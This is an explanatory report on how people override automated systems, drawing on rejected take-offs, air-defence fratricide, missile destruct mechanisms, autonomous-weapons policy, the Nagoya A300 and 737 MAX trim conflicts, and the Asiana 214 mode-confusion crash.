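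Many airlines let only the captain reject a take-off, so handing over the controls can add more delay when the first officer is flying. Boeing had 48 pilots make stop-or-go decisions near V1 in a simulator for Roberson and Shontz's *A Study of Decision Making and Performance in Rejected Takeoffs* (1992). Stops that the first officer both called and performed left the least runway to spare, so Boeing recommended that captains do both. Van Es points out that there were only six such trials, with an experienced Boeing captain playing the first officer. Boeing became more confident in the recommendation after an airline tested its own crews.

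Better training may have helped, but less than hoped. In 1993 the industry released a training package on rejected take-offs. The rate of accidents and serious incidents after late rejections was about 25% lower in the following years than from 1980 to 1993, but Van Es could not separate the effect of training from that of better engines, better tyres and suppressed warnings. The share of wrong decisions fell only from 51% to 44%.

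### Cease fire, hold fire and steering away

A pilot has a stretch of runway in which to reject a take-off. With many weapons, firing is the commitment point, although some crews can still intervene afterwards.

Air-defence crews have two similar-sounding orders that differ in what happens to missiles already in flight. In US and NATO usage, under "cease fire" a unit stops firing at a target but keeps tracking it, and missiles already in flight continue to intercept. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, prevent missiles already in flight from intercepting, for example by destroying them.

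An officer who realises that the target is a friendly aircraft needs to order "hold fire", because "cease fire" would prevent a second shot but let the first one hit. "Hold fire" can stop a missile in flight only if that is technically possible. A shoulder-fired heat-seeking missile guides itself, and its crew cannot command it after launch. Pilots and ground forces also use the codeword ABORT, which *Multiservice Brevity Codes*, a US military list, defines as a call to cease an action, attack, event or mission. That definition leaves open what happens to a weapon already released.

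Crews can redirect some guided weapons after firing them. A laser-guided missile flies towards a laser spot that someone holds on the target, so moving the spot moves the point of impact. The crew can choose an empty area nearby before firing, then steer the missile there if a civilian walks into view. As with V1, people make part of the decision in advance, when they have time to look for a safe alternative.

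Suppose such a missile flies for 20 seconds and needs the last five to turn far enough away. If a civilian appears after 12 seconds, the crew has three seconds to notice, decide and move the laser. If the civilian appears after 16 seconds, the missile can no longer reach the empty area, and moving the laser might only shift the explosion towards someone else. The missile explodes even if the crew diverts it in time, so somebody also has to check that the chosen area has stayed empty.

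### Recalling or destroying a missile after launch

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, which would leave far more time for an override than an airline pilot has. Yet the United States cannot recall or destroy its operational nuclear missiles in flight.

Bombers can turn back after take-off. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved a system called Positive Control, under which nuclear-armed bombers could take off in a crisis and circle near the Arctic until they received an order to attack or return, according to the National Security Archive. This let the authorities get the bombers safely off the ground without committing to war, which they could not do with ballistic missiles.

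The main argument against adding a way to disable a nuclear missile in flight is that an enemy might use it. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who reported that missiles on test flights usually carried explosives that could destroy them by remote control. Strategic Air Command, which ran the US nuclear bomber and missile force, refused to put them on operational missiles because the Soviets might learn to set them off. Amida also reports the objection that insiders could use a recall mechanism to disable the weapons.

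On the other side, the physicist Sherman Frankel pointed out in 1990 that the two countries had already promised, in their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, to make every effort to destroy or render harmless any weapon of their own involved in an unauthorised or accidental incident. That promise is hard to keep for a missile in flight without some way to reach it.

The disagreement depends on how likely a missile is to launch by mistake and how likely an enemy is to gain control of the destruct command, and nobody can measure either probability well. Modern encryption strengthens Frankel's argument by making the command harder to forge, but it protects less against an insider who has the codes. Missiles also deter an attack less if the enemy believes it can disable them, even if it can't.

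On test flights and space launches, by contrast, engineers routinely fit a destruct mechanism. A range-safety officer traditionally tracks the rocket and sends the destruct command if the rocket crosses limits set before the flight. The officer must act early enough that the wreckage falls in an empty area. At two kilometres a second, the rocket travels another six kilometres during a three-second delay.

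Onboard systems remove the officer's reaction time. Since 2017, SpaceX has flown Falcon 9 rockets with a computer that compares the rocket's position with preset limits and triggers its destruction if it crosses them. People still choose the limits, but nobody has to judge the flight as it happens. Destruction can still be delayed, however. On the first Starship launch, in April 2023, the rocket held together for about 40 seconds after its destruct system activated, according to SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk.

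### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot is an Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptors towards them. In its automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless an operator halts the engagement. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator has to start each engagement.

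A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The Tornado did not reply to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

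*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Patriot operators were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond. In some of the 2003 incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required human approval, and a person approved an engagement on a track the system had wrongly identified.

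The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed a series of human and machine failures. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the mission. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while there were only nine ballistic-missile attacks. Crews ready for a barrage of missiles were therefore working mostly among friendly aircraft.

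The Navy has a very similar system, Aegis, which can also fire automatically unless somebody halts it. But Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy gives more weight to human judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might not be working.

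This approach has also failed. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had struck another US ship the year before.

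The contrast is useful, but it doesn't show which approach is safer. We can learn little about error rates from two Patriot shootings and one Aegis shooting without knowing how many aircraft each system tracked and how many mistakes its operators caught. The training manual also dates from three years after the *Vincennes* shooting, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. The Navy may have stressed scepticism partly because of that shooting.

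### A veto that lasts only seconds

The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis give the operator a veto window, a period in which a person can cancel an action that otherwise goes ahead. A veto reduces the share of mistakes among the engagements that go ahead only if the operator cancels a larger share of mistaken engagements than of correct ones, so the window does not by itself show that a human is in control.

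Suppose a system begins 100 engagements, five of them mistaken. An operator who cannot tell which are mistaken and cancels one in ten at random will stop, on average, 0.5 mistaken engagements and 9.5 correct ones. An operator who cancels 80% of the mistaken engagements and 2% of the correct ones will stop four mistaken engagements and about two correct ones. Only the second operator makes the system more accurate, although both have the same cancel button.

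To do better than chance, the operator needs evidence that the system lacks or has misread, and getting it takes time. In a ten-second window, an operator who needs about three seconds to notice the alert and press a button has seven left for judgement. That may be enough to read an aircraft's altitude from a screen, but it is probably too short to call another unit, describe the track and get an answer. An operator who can't look elsewhere has to judge the system's decision from the same data the system used.

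Operators also have a reason not to use the veto. If the target is a real missile, cancelling may kill the people the system protects. If shooting a friendly aircraft and letting a real missile through are equally bad, the operator should cancel only when the target is more likely than not to be friendly. A vague doubt doesn't meet that threshold, and operators can seldom find stronger evidence in a few seconds.

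More time would help, but the 2003 and 1988 cases show that it isn't sufficient. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still trusted a wrong classification. The *Vincennes* crew had correct information and misread it. A longer window works only if operators have an independent source of information, know how the system tends to fail and have permission to wait.

A few seconds to veto an action can still give people real control in narrow cases, when they have made the difficult decisions beforehand, as they have for terrain alarms. An air-defence operator who already knows that a friendly aircraft is due on a certain route could cancel an engagement there almost at once. An operator who first sees an unfamiliar track when the countdown begins has much weaker control.

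### What governments require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on these weapons. Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon with autonomous functions will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's AI principles also require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

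These provisions differ slightly but significantly from the Department of Defense's 2012 version, which required measures that would "ensure" such behaviour and mentioned limits on time but not on area. Paul Scharre, in notes published by the think tank CNAS (2023), called the newer wording, "sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. Another change made the rules stricter, because a weapon previously only had to "seek" further human input before continuing and now has to "obtain" it, so an unanswered request is no longer enough.

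The directive exempts some of the fastest systems from its special review by senior officials. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only equipment as targets. The directive's definition requires that the operator be able to intervene before the weapon causes unacceptable damage. This test is sensible because it compares override latency with the time available, but the directive gives no minimum number of seconds. Its wording on ending engagements also leaves open whether a missile already in flight has to stop, which is the difference between "cease fire" and "hold fire". In the wider dispute over which weapons count as autonomous, Tan (2026) argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

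International rules are less developed. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years on elements of a possible agreement. Under its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that people can deactivate autonomous weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The draft does not define "timely". Because of the "and/or", a weapon that destroys itself when a timer runs out would satisfy the provision even if no human could deactivate it after launch.

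In September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging states to keep the text's reference to the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus that month, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. But another United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye put its own interpretation on record, saying that the references to human judgement and control should not imply constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

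In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The restriction on objects would matter most for weapons nobody can call off, because a target's status can change after launch. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target when a commander launches the weapon but an unlawful one by the time the weapon strikes. A warship is much less likely to change status in between. Earlier drafts contained the restriction to military objects by nature, but the July 2026 draft dropped it.

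The treaty's member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). On 21 November the states agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument, but left open whether it would be binding. The conference's president told AFP that they chose the word "elaborate" because some states had objected to "negotiate".

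## Control conflict: when human and automation act at once

When a person and an automated system work against each other, their inputs may cancel out for a while, so that little seems to happen. Meanwhile, the system can increase its opposing input without the person knowing. This happened to the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. The aircraft crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

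### The approach to Nagoya

Two parts of an airliner's tail raise and lower the nose. The elevators are hinged flaps that the pilot moves by pushing or pulling the control wheel. They sit on the back of the stabiliser, a larger surface that tilts slowly and carries the steady part of the load, so that the pilot doesn't have to hold the wheel forward or back constantly. Pilots call adjusting the stabiliser "trimming". On the A300, the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so tilting the stabiliser by one degree has a much larger effect than moving the elevators by one degree.

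The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever at about 1,070 feet, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). The lever selects go-around mode, which crews use to abandon a landing and climb away. It sits just below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as fingers closing around the knob. Thrust rose and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed the mistake, told the first officer to disengage the mode and had him push the nose down.

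Thirteen seconds after the slip, someone engaged both autopilots. The commission could not determine who, but thought the crew may have wanted help getting back to the descent path. Go-around mode was still selected, so the autopilots commanded a climb. The first officer's push overpowered their command to the elevators, but the autopilots still controlled the stabiliser and tilted it nose-up to produce the climb that the elevators were preventing.

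| Time | Event | Stabiliser, nose-up | Elevators, nose-down | Nose above horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:18 | Autopilots engaged | 5.3° | 3.5° | 5.3° |
| 20:14:37 | Stabiliser reaches its limit | 12.3° | 8.5° | 3.5° |
| 20:14:49 | Autopilots disengaged | 12.3° | 9.9° | 5.5° |
| 20:14:57 | Automatic thrust increase | 12.3° | 9.9° | 8.6° |
| 20:15:03 | Captain takes over | 12.3° | 14.1° | 10.6° |
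| 20:15:11 | Captain decides to go around | 12.3° | 14.1° | 21.5° |
| 20:15:25 | Stall warning | 8.1° | 11.7° | 52.2° |

For about the first 20 seconds, the crew had little reason to suspect any of this from the flight path, because the first officer had also reduced thrust and the aircraft began to descend as he wanted. He could feel the wheel resisting and seems to have pressed the trim switch three times to reduce the resistance, but the switch does nothing while an autopilot is engaged. The captain pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The crew probably tried to leave that mode by pressing the landing mode button, which cannot cancel go-around mode on its own.

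The first officer disengaged the autopilots after 31 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilots had put it. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. Eight seconds after the disengagement, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became steep enough to trigger an automatic stall protection, which increased the thrust. With the stabiliser fully nose-up, the extra thrust raised this aircraft's nose further.

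The captain then took over and pushed the wheel as far forward as it would go. He reduced thrust but found that the nose was still rising. He gave up the landing and added thrust again to go around. The aircraft climbed steeply to about 1,700 feet, losing speed, and stalled. He pulled the wheel back only when the aircraft was already diving. It hit the ground 56 seconds after the first officer had disengaged the autopilots.

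The captain trimmed the stabiliser towards nose-down only in short bursts, so the commission concluded that he did not know how far out of position it was. Indicators and a pair of turning wheels between the pilots showed its movement, but these were outside the pilots' normal view in a dark cockpit. Airbus had originally designed an audible signal to sound when the stabiliser moved, in both manual and automatic flight. The British regulator asked Airbus to reduce the noise during the last moments of automatic landings, and Airbus removed it in response whenever an autopilot was in command.

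### How opposition accumulates

Control engineers would call the stabiliser's movement a form of wind-up, in which a controller's corrective effort builds up while something opposes its commands. For example, suppose a controller is meant to keep a trolley on a mark, but a person holds the trolley slightly to one side. For every second the trolley stays off the mark, the controller adds one unit of force, and the person pushes back just hard enough to keep the trolley still.

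After ten seconds, the person and the controller are each pushing with ten units of force in opposite directions, and the trolley has not moved. If the person lets go, the controller's ten units act unopposed. At the beginning, one unit would have been enough to start the trolley back towards the mark. The trolley now overshoots the mark, because this controller starts to reduce its force only after the trolley has crossed it.

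Struggling against the automation is also dangerous. If its opposing force grows by one unit per second, a person who can resist only eight units will start to lose ground after eight seconds. A stronger person who holds on for twenty seconds will face twenty units of force on letting go.

Switching the controller off solves the problem only if the force it has stored disappears too. At Nagoya it did not, because the stabiliser stayed tilted after the pilots disengaged the autopilots. The autopilots had taken about 18 seconds to tilt it by seven degrees, and if the pilots' switch moved it at the same rate, reversing this would have taken another 18 seconds of continuous trimming. The pilots had 36 seconds between disengaging the autopilots and the stall warning, but only eight before the thrust increased.

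### Three earlier incidents and an unfitted modification

Airbus crews had experienced this conflict three times before, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission described each flight. The table also includes Nagoya for comparison.

| Flight | Autopilot mode when the conflict began | Highest nose angle | Lowest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A300-600, March 1985 | Altitude hold | 24° | 119 knots |
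| A300B4, Helsinki, January 1989 | Go-around | 35.5° | 94 knots |
| A310, Moscow, February 1991 | Go-around | 88° | 30 knots |
| A300-600R, Nagoya, April 1994 | Go-around | 53° | Under 75 knots |

The pilots had ordinary reasons to push the control column forward. In 1985 the crew apparently believed that the autopilot was off and wanted to keep descending. The captain at Helsinki had triggered go-around mode by accident, as the first officer at Nagoya later did. The captain wanted to spare his passengers an unpleasant pull-up. At Moscow, air traffic control had told the crew to go around, and the pilot was trying to make the lightly loaded aircraft climb more gently.

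The Moscow flight shows most clearly why the release matters. The pilot's push did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode. When the aircraft neared its selected altitude, the autopilot automatically changed to a mode in which the same push did disconnect it. By then the stabiliser had moved to 12 degrees nose-up. The crew believed the autopilot was still engaged and did not realise what the stabiliser was doing. The aircraft pitched up until it was almost vertical, stalled, dived and climbed again, four times in all, reaching 11,755 feet on the last climb. The crew recovered by reducing thrust and unintentionally trimming nose-down.

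In response to the 1985 incident, Airbus had changed the autopilot to disconnect when a pilot pushed or pulled with more than 15 kilograms of force, except in go-around mode and the final part of an automatic landing. In June 1993, more than two years after Moscow, Airbus offered a further modification that extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. The commission thought this modification would have prevented the abnormal stabiliser position at Nagoya.

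Airbus classed the modification as "recommended", one step below "mandatory". China Airlines decided to install it whenever a flight control computer next needed repair, and none needed repair before the accident. The commission partly blamed Airbus for the airline's decision, because Airbus had not clearly explained why the change mattered. After the crash, Taiwan's authorities ordered prompt installation, and the airline finished within about four months.

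The crew's training was also incomplete. The captain had trained in a Thai simulator that, according to French and Taiwanese officials, did not reproduce what happens when a pilot overrides the autopilot in go-around mode. The first officer used the same simulator for periodic training, but he had first trained in France, where his instructor's checklist included a demonstration of autopilot misuse in a go-around. The instructor marked the item as done, but investigators could not establish how he had taught it. They also could not establish whether the Thai simulator's limitation had any bearing on the accident.

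Reading the manual might not have helped much. It warned against overriding the autopilot in these modes when it was working normally, but it also presented the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot. A pilot who doesn't understand why the aircraft is climbing may reasonably suspect that the autopilot is faulty. A separate function let A300 pilots assist the autopilot by applying force to the wheel as the aircraft lined up with the approach path. The commission suspected that using this function had taught the crew that they could safely push against the autopilot at any point in the approach.

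### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Nagoya, the pilot opposed the autopilot continuously. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots countered an automatic function that then started again. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing's MAX had a function called MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It operated with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. On both flights, a single sensor gave false readings. Each time MCAS activated, it could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switch on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released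 the switch.

A pilot therefore had to undo the whole movement each time. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 2 degrees each time, after five rounds the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees further nose-down than at the start. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and kept the aircraft under control. He then handed over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

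Two familiar ways of overpowering the stabiliser also failed. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric trim from running nose-down. Boeing bypassed this cutout for MCAS, which it designed to work while a pilot was pulling back. The other method was to cut electric power to the trim motor and turn a wheel by hand. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but the stabiliser was already well out of position and the aircraft was flying fast, so the force of the air made the wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew apparently restored the power to use the electric trim, and MCAS activated again.

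Cutting power to the trim motor could work if a crew did it soon enough, because an opposing function is much easier to switch off before it has moved the aircraft far from balance. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power, trimmed by hand and reached Jakarta.

Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time they showed a high angle of attack, so that repeated activations could no longer add up. It also limited how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, so that pilots could always counter it by pulling back on the control column alone.

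### The American rules on overriding an autopilot

*Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), published in the Federal Register, sets out the FAA's new standards for autopilots and related systems and cites Nagoya among the accidents that led to them. It also cites a 1996 accident in which an American Airlines MD-11 pitched up violently during a descent, subjecting the people on board to 2.3 times normal gravity and injuring four. After that accident, US investigators asked for autopilots that would not cause such upsets when a pilot moved the controls.

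The resulting regulation, 14 CFR 25.1329, prohibits an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force. It took effect 12 years after Nagoya and covers new designs and some changes to existing ones, so it did not automatically apply to every airliner in service. The FAA's nonbinding guidance, AC 25.1329-1C, explains how manufacturers can comply, but they may show compliance in another way.

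Under FAA guidance, the autopilot should disconnect when a pilot applies a "significant" force, meaning one consistent with an intention to overpower it. On some aircraft types, the FAA has found 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) to be significant outside the approach. If a pilot pushes steadily but not hard enough to disconnect the autopilot, the automatic trim should not run against the pilot if a later disconnection would then make the aircraft move unacceptably. This prevents wind-up by stopping opposing trim from building up in the stabiliser.

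The regulation also limits the transient when the autopilot disconnects. In normal conditions the transient must be minor, meaning it doesn't significantly reduce safety margins and the crew can easily handle it. In rarer conditions, such as severe icing or a system failure, it may be larger, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The pitch-up at Moscow would have exceeded both limits.

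If a large transient is possible, the crew should get a warning before the autopilot disconnects, which the FAA calls "bark before bite". For example, one wing may collect more ice than the other while the autopilot holds the aircraft level without alerting the crew. If the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority and disconnects, the aircraft may roll before the pilots have their hands on the controls. The FAA generally prefers the autopilot to stay engaged here and alert the crew, who can then take hold of the controls and disconnect it.

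These provisions would have helped at Nagoya, but their wording does not include MCAS on the MAX. The bans on creating a hazard when a pilot applies an override force cover the autopilot and automatic thrust, and MCAS worked with the autopilot off. Pilots fighting the stabiliser have the same problem whichever computer is moving it, so a rule on overrides should cover any function that can oppose the pilot.

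### How hard a pilot should have to push

An autopilot that disconnects too easily may leave nobody flying the aircraft. The FAA's guidance gives the example of a pilot who bumps the control column while getting into or out of a seat. The danger is greater if the crew doesn't notice, as on the Eastern Air Lines flight that descended into the ground near Miami in 1972. Today a disconnection must set off a visual warning and a distinctive sound. These warnings make an accidental disconnection less dangerous, but they don't give a crew near the ground more time to respond.

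For this reason, the FAA has accepted higher disconnection forces during some approaches, landings and go-arounds. After Nagoya, US accident investigators recommended that a specified control input should disconnect the Airbus autopilots regardless of altitude or mode. Airbus had already developed a modification, but it did not cover go-arounds below 400 feet. The Japanese commission warned that a crew who held the wheel forward during such a go-around could still move the stabiliser nose-up without realising it.

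Each position has a good argument for it. Someone who brushes the wheel during an automatic landing in fog could disconnect the autopilot a few seconds before touchdown and cause an accident. But a rule that changes with altitude and mode is hard to remember under stress. The Moscow crew met a particularly confusing version, in which the same push at first left the autopilot engaged and then disconnected it.

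A higher threshold can also leave more force behind after a deliberate disconnection. Suppose the trolley's controller switches off when the person's push reaches five units, by which point it has stored five units of force. Raising the threshold to ten prevents more accidental disconnections but doubles the force left over from each deliberate one, assuming the stored force remains as it did in the stabiliser. Designers can avoid this problem by stopping the controller from accumulating force while someone opposes it. The trim provision is therefore more important than the exact threshold in pounds.

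Even so, force is an imperfect measure of what a pilot wants. The pilot at Moscow and the first officer at Nagoya both pushed forward, but the pilot wanted a gentler climb and the first officer wanted to descend and land. Disconnecting the autopilot would have suited the first officer better. The Moscow pilot might have been content with a shallower climb on autopilot, although flying by hand would have been safer than pushing against it.

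### What conflict does to the operator

A crew in conflict with a machine also has to work out why the machine is acting against their inputs. In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (2012), Frédéric Dehais and colleagues tested how well people do this. Thirteen participants supervised a ground robot from a distance as it looked for a target. At a critical moment, the robot's battery ran low and it began to return to base on its own. The display showed the low battery, so participants had the information they needed to understand why.

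Most of them nevertheless persisted with the target. Their heart rates rose, and their gaze narrowed to part of the display. Dehais and colleagues interpret this as attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one goal or source of information and misses others. An operator might also miss an extra warning light if it appears where they aren't looking. In a related experiment, reported in *Mitigation of conflicts with automation* (2011), the researchers briefly replaced the information on which operators had fixated with an explanation of the robot's behaviour. This helped the operators abandon their original goal.

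The crew at Nagoya may have had the same difficulty. They kept trying to regain the descent path while the wheel's resistance and the go-around display indicated a different problem. But the experiment was small and staged only one conflict with a robot, so it cannot show how often pilots would react this way. The first officer also had reasons to keep quiet that the experiment did not reproduce. He had made the original mistake, and the captain was giving him one instruction after another.

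Conflict in a car is usually milder, because a driver can overpower the steering motor. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, 2026) compares two ways of combining a driver's steering with a computer's. In the study, 24 people drove a simulated car along a rural road at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour, overtaking slower traffic. In haptic shared control, the driver and the computer could both turn the wheel at once, and the driver felt the computer's steering through it. In traded control, the computer stopped steering entirely when the driver applied more than a small torque.

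That threshold was 0.2 newton-metres, or roughly one newton at the rim of an ordinary steering wheel, about the weight of a small apple. The FAA's 25 pounds is more than 100 times that force. The computer began to take over again only after the driver had stayed below the threshold for more than a second, and it did so gradually. This avoids a sudden struggle over the wheel, but if the driver lets go, nobody steers for that second and the car travels about 14 metres.

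Each participant completed four drives in each mode. On every drive, the computer failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene to avoid a collision. After each drive, participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 10, including one about whether the car had understood their intentions. The more the driver's and computer's steering torques conflicted, the less the drivers felt the car understood them. In their comments, drivers said they disliked resistance to their steering and mismatches between their intentions and the car's, but welcomed gentle guidance that agreed with what they were trying to do.

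The computer in this study calculated its steering from the car's position relative to a planned path. Unlike the autopilot's at Nagoya, its resistance did not necessarily grow the longer a driver opposed it. A driver who let go too soon was still in danger, because the computer would steer back towards the same path and perhaps the same motorcyclist.

The finding is about how drivers feel, and it doesn't show that conflict caused crashes or that either mode is safer. The participants were all between 23 and 36 and came from the university's student and research community. They also knew that the automation might fail, whereas a driver who isn't expecting a failure may trust the resistance in the wheel and stop steering against it. George and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They deliberately used simple versions of both modes, without the warnings a real car might give.

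## Automation surprise: when operators do not know what their override did

An override can do what the operator wanted and still leave them with a false idea of what the machine will do next. In July 2013, a pilot approaching San Francisco pulled back the thrust levers of a Boeing 777 because the aircraft had unexpectedly started to climb. The engines went to idle, as he wanted. But the movement also stopped the automatic throttle from controlling the aircraft's speed, and for about a minute none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed this. The aircraft slowed too much and hit a seawall in front of the runway.

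### Surprise, mode confusion and conflict

Drawing on earlier work with Charles Billings, Woods and Sarter (1998) write in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that an automation surprise can be an unexpected action or a failure to act. The trouble usually starts earlier, when the crew becomes mistaken about what the system is doing.

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode is active. A pilot can be confused for several minutes before anything surprising happens, and may never discover the mistake if the flight goes as planned. Surprise also differs from startle, which Landman (2017) describes as a physical reaction to something sudden or intense. For example, a gradual loss of speed can surprise a pilot without startling them.

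In a control conflict such as the one at Nagoya, the person and the machine oppose each other. Mode confusion can occur even when the machine carries out the operator's command exactly, because the operator may be wrong about what else the command changed. Pilots can't feel a change of mode the way they can feel a control wheel pushing back.

### How modes change without the operator noticing

According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing.

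The same input can also have different effects in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots set either the rate or the angle of descent in the same display window. There, 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is only about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who confused the two could descend four times as fast as intended.

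Some modes change by themselves. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, a pilot can set a rate of climb or descent, but if this takes the airspeed outside a target range, the system abandons that rate and changes mode. Other changes are side effects of an input made for a different reason. The Airbus A320 had a mode called "open descent", which set the engines to idle, and pilots could enter it in at least three ways. One was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Sarter and Woods believe this contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990, because the crew probably didn't know the aircraft was within that range. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle. The accident killed 92 people, according to the FAA's *Air France Flight 072, F-GITA*, a case study of a later accident.

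The cockpit does show these changes, usually as a few letters on the main flight display. Pilots have to look at the right moment and know what the letters imply. They can miss larger changes too. In a simulator experiment, Sarter and Woods switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, which made the related indications disappear from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display.

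### Asiana Flight 214

The pilot flying the 777 into San Francisco was an experienced captain training on a new type of aircraft. His instructor had about 3,200 hours on the 777, and a third pilot was observing. The aircraft was too high for most of the approach. To descend faster, the trainee selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has set. Less than a minute earlier, he had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. An investigator told the Flight Safety Foundation that the trainee had apparently forgotten this. The aircraft was at about 1,500 feet, so the system began a climb.

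The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which normally moves the levers, to a mode called HOLD, in which the levers stay where the pilot puts them. In flight level change mode, the autopilot controls speed by raising and lowering the nose, so with the autopilot also disconnected, no automatic system was controlling the aircraft's speed.

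The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the approach from the flight recorders. Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* quotes the NTSB's timings at length, and the table lists the main events.

| Time | Event | Height | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:29 | Autopilot disconnected | 1,500 ft | 169 knots |
| 11:26:33 | Levers reach idle, autothrottle changes to HOLD | – | – |
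| 11:26:38 | Crew sets a target speed of 137 knots | 1,300 ft | 165 knots |
| 11:27:15 | Aircraft slows to the target speed | 500 ft | 137 knots |
| 11:27:31 | Runway lights show aircraft far too low | 219 ft | 122 knots |
| 11:27:39 | Cockpit alert sounds | 124 ft | 114 knots |
| 11:27:43 | Instructor pushes the levers forward | 90 ft | 110 knots |
| 11:27:46 | Stall warning | 39 ft | 103 knots |

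For the first 42 seconds after the change to HOLD, the aircraft flew faster than its target speed. A working autothrottle would also have kept the engines near idle to slow it down, so the levers and the falling speed gave the crew no sign that anything was wrong. Only the word HOLD on the display distinguished the two cases. After the speed fell below the target, the crew had 28 seconds of increasingly clear evidence before the instructor added thrust. By then the engines could not respond quickly enough to prevent the crash, which killed three of the 291 passengers.

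The trainee told investigators that he believed the autothrottle was "always working". Lacagnina (2014) reports in *Mismanaged Descent* that other Asiana pilots and instructors had similar misunderstandings. The instructor did not suspect a problem with the autothrottle until about 200 feet.

The crew also made mistakes that had little to do with modes. They managed the descent badly and continued an approach that the airline's rules required them to abandon at 500 feet. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) lists these mistakes and the unintended deactivation of speed control among the probable causes. It lists the complexity of the automation, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, as contributing factors.

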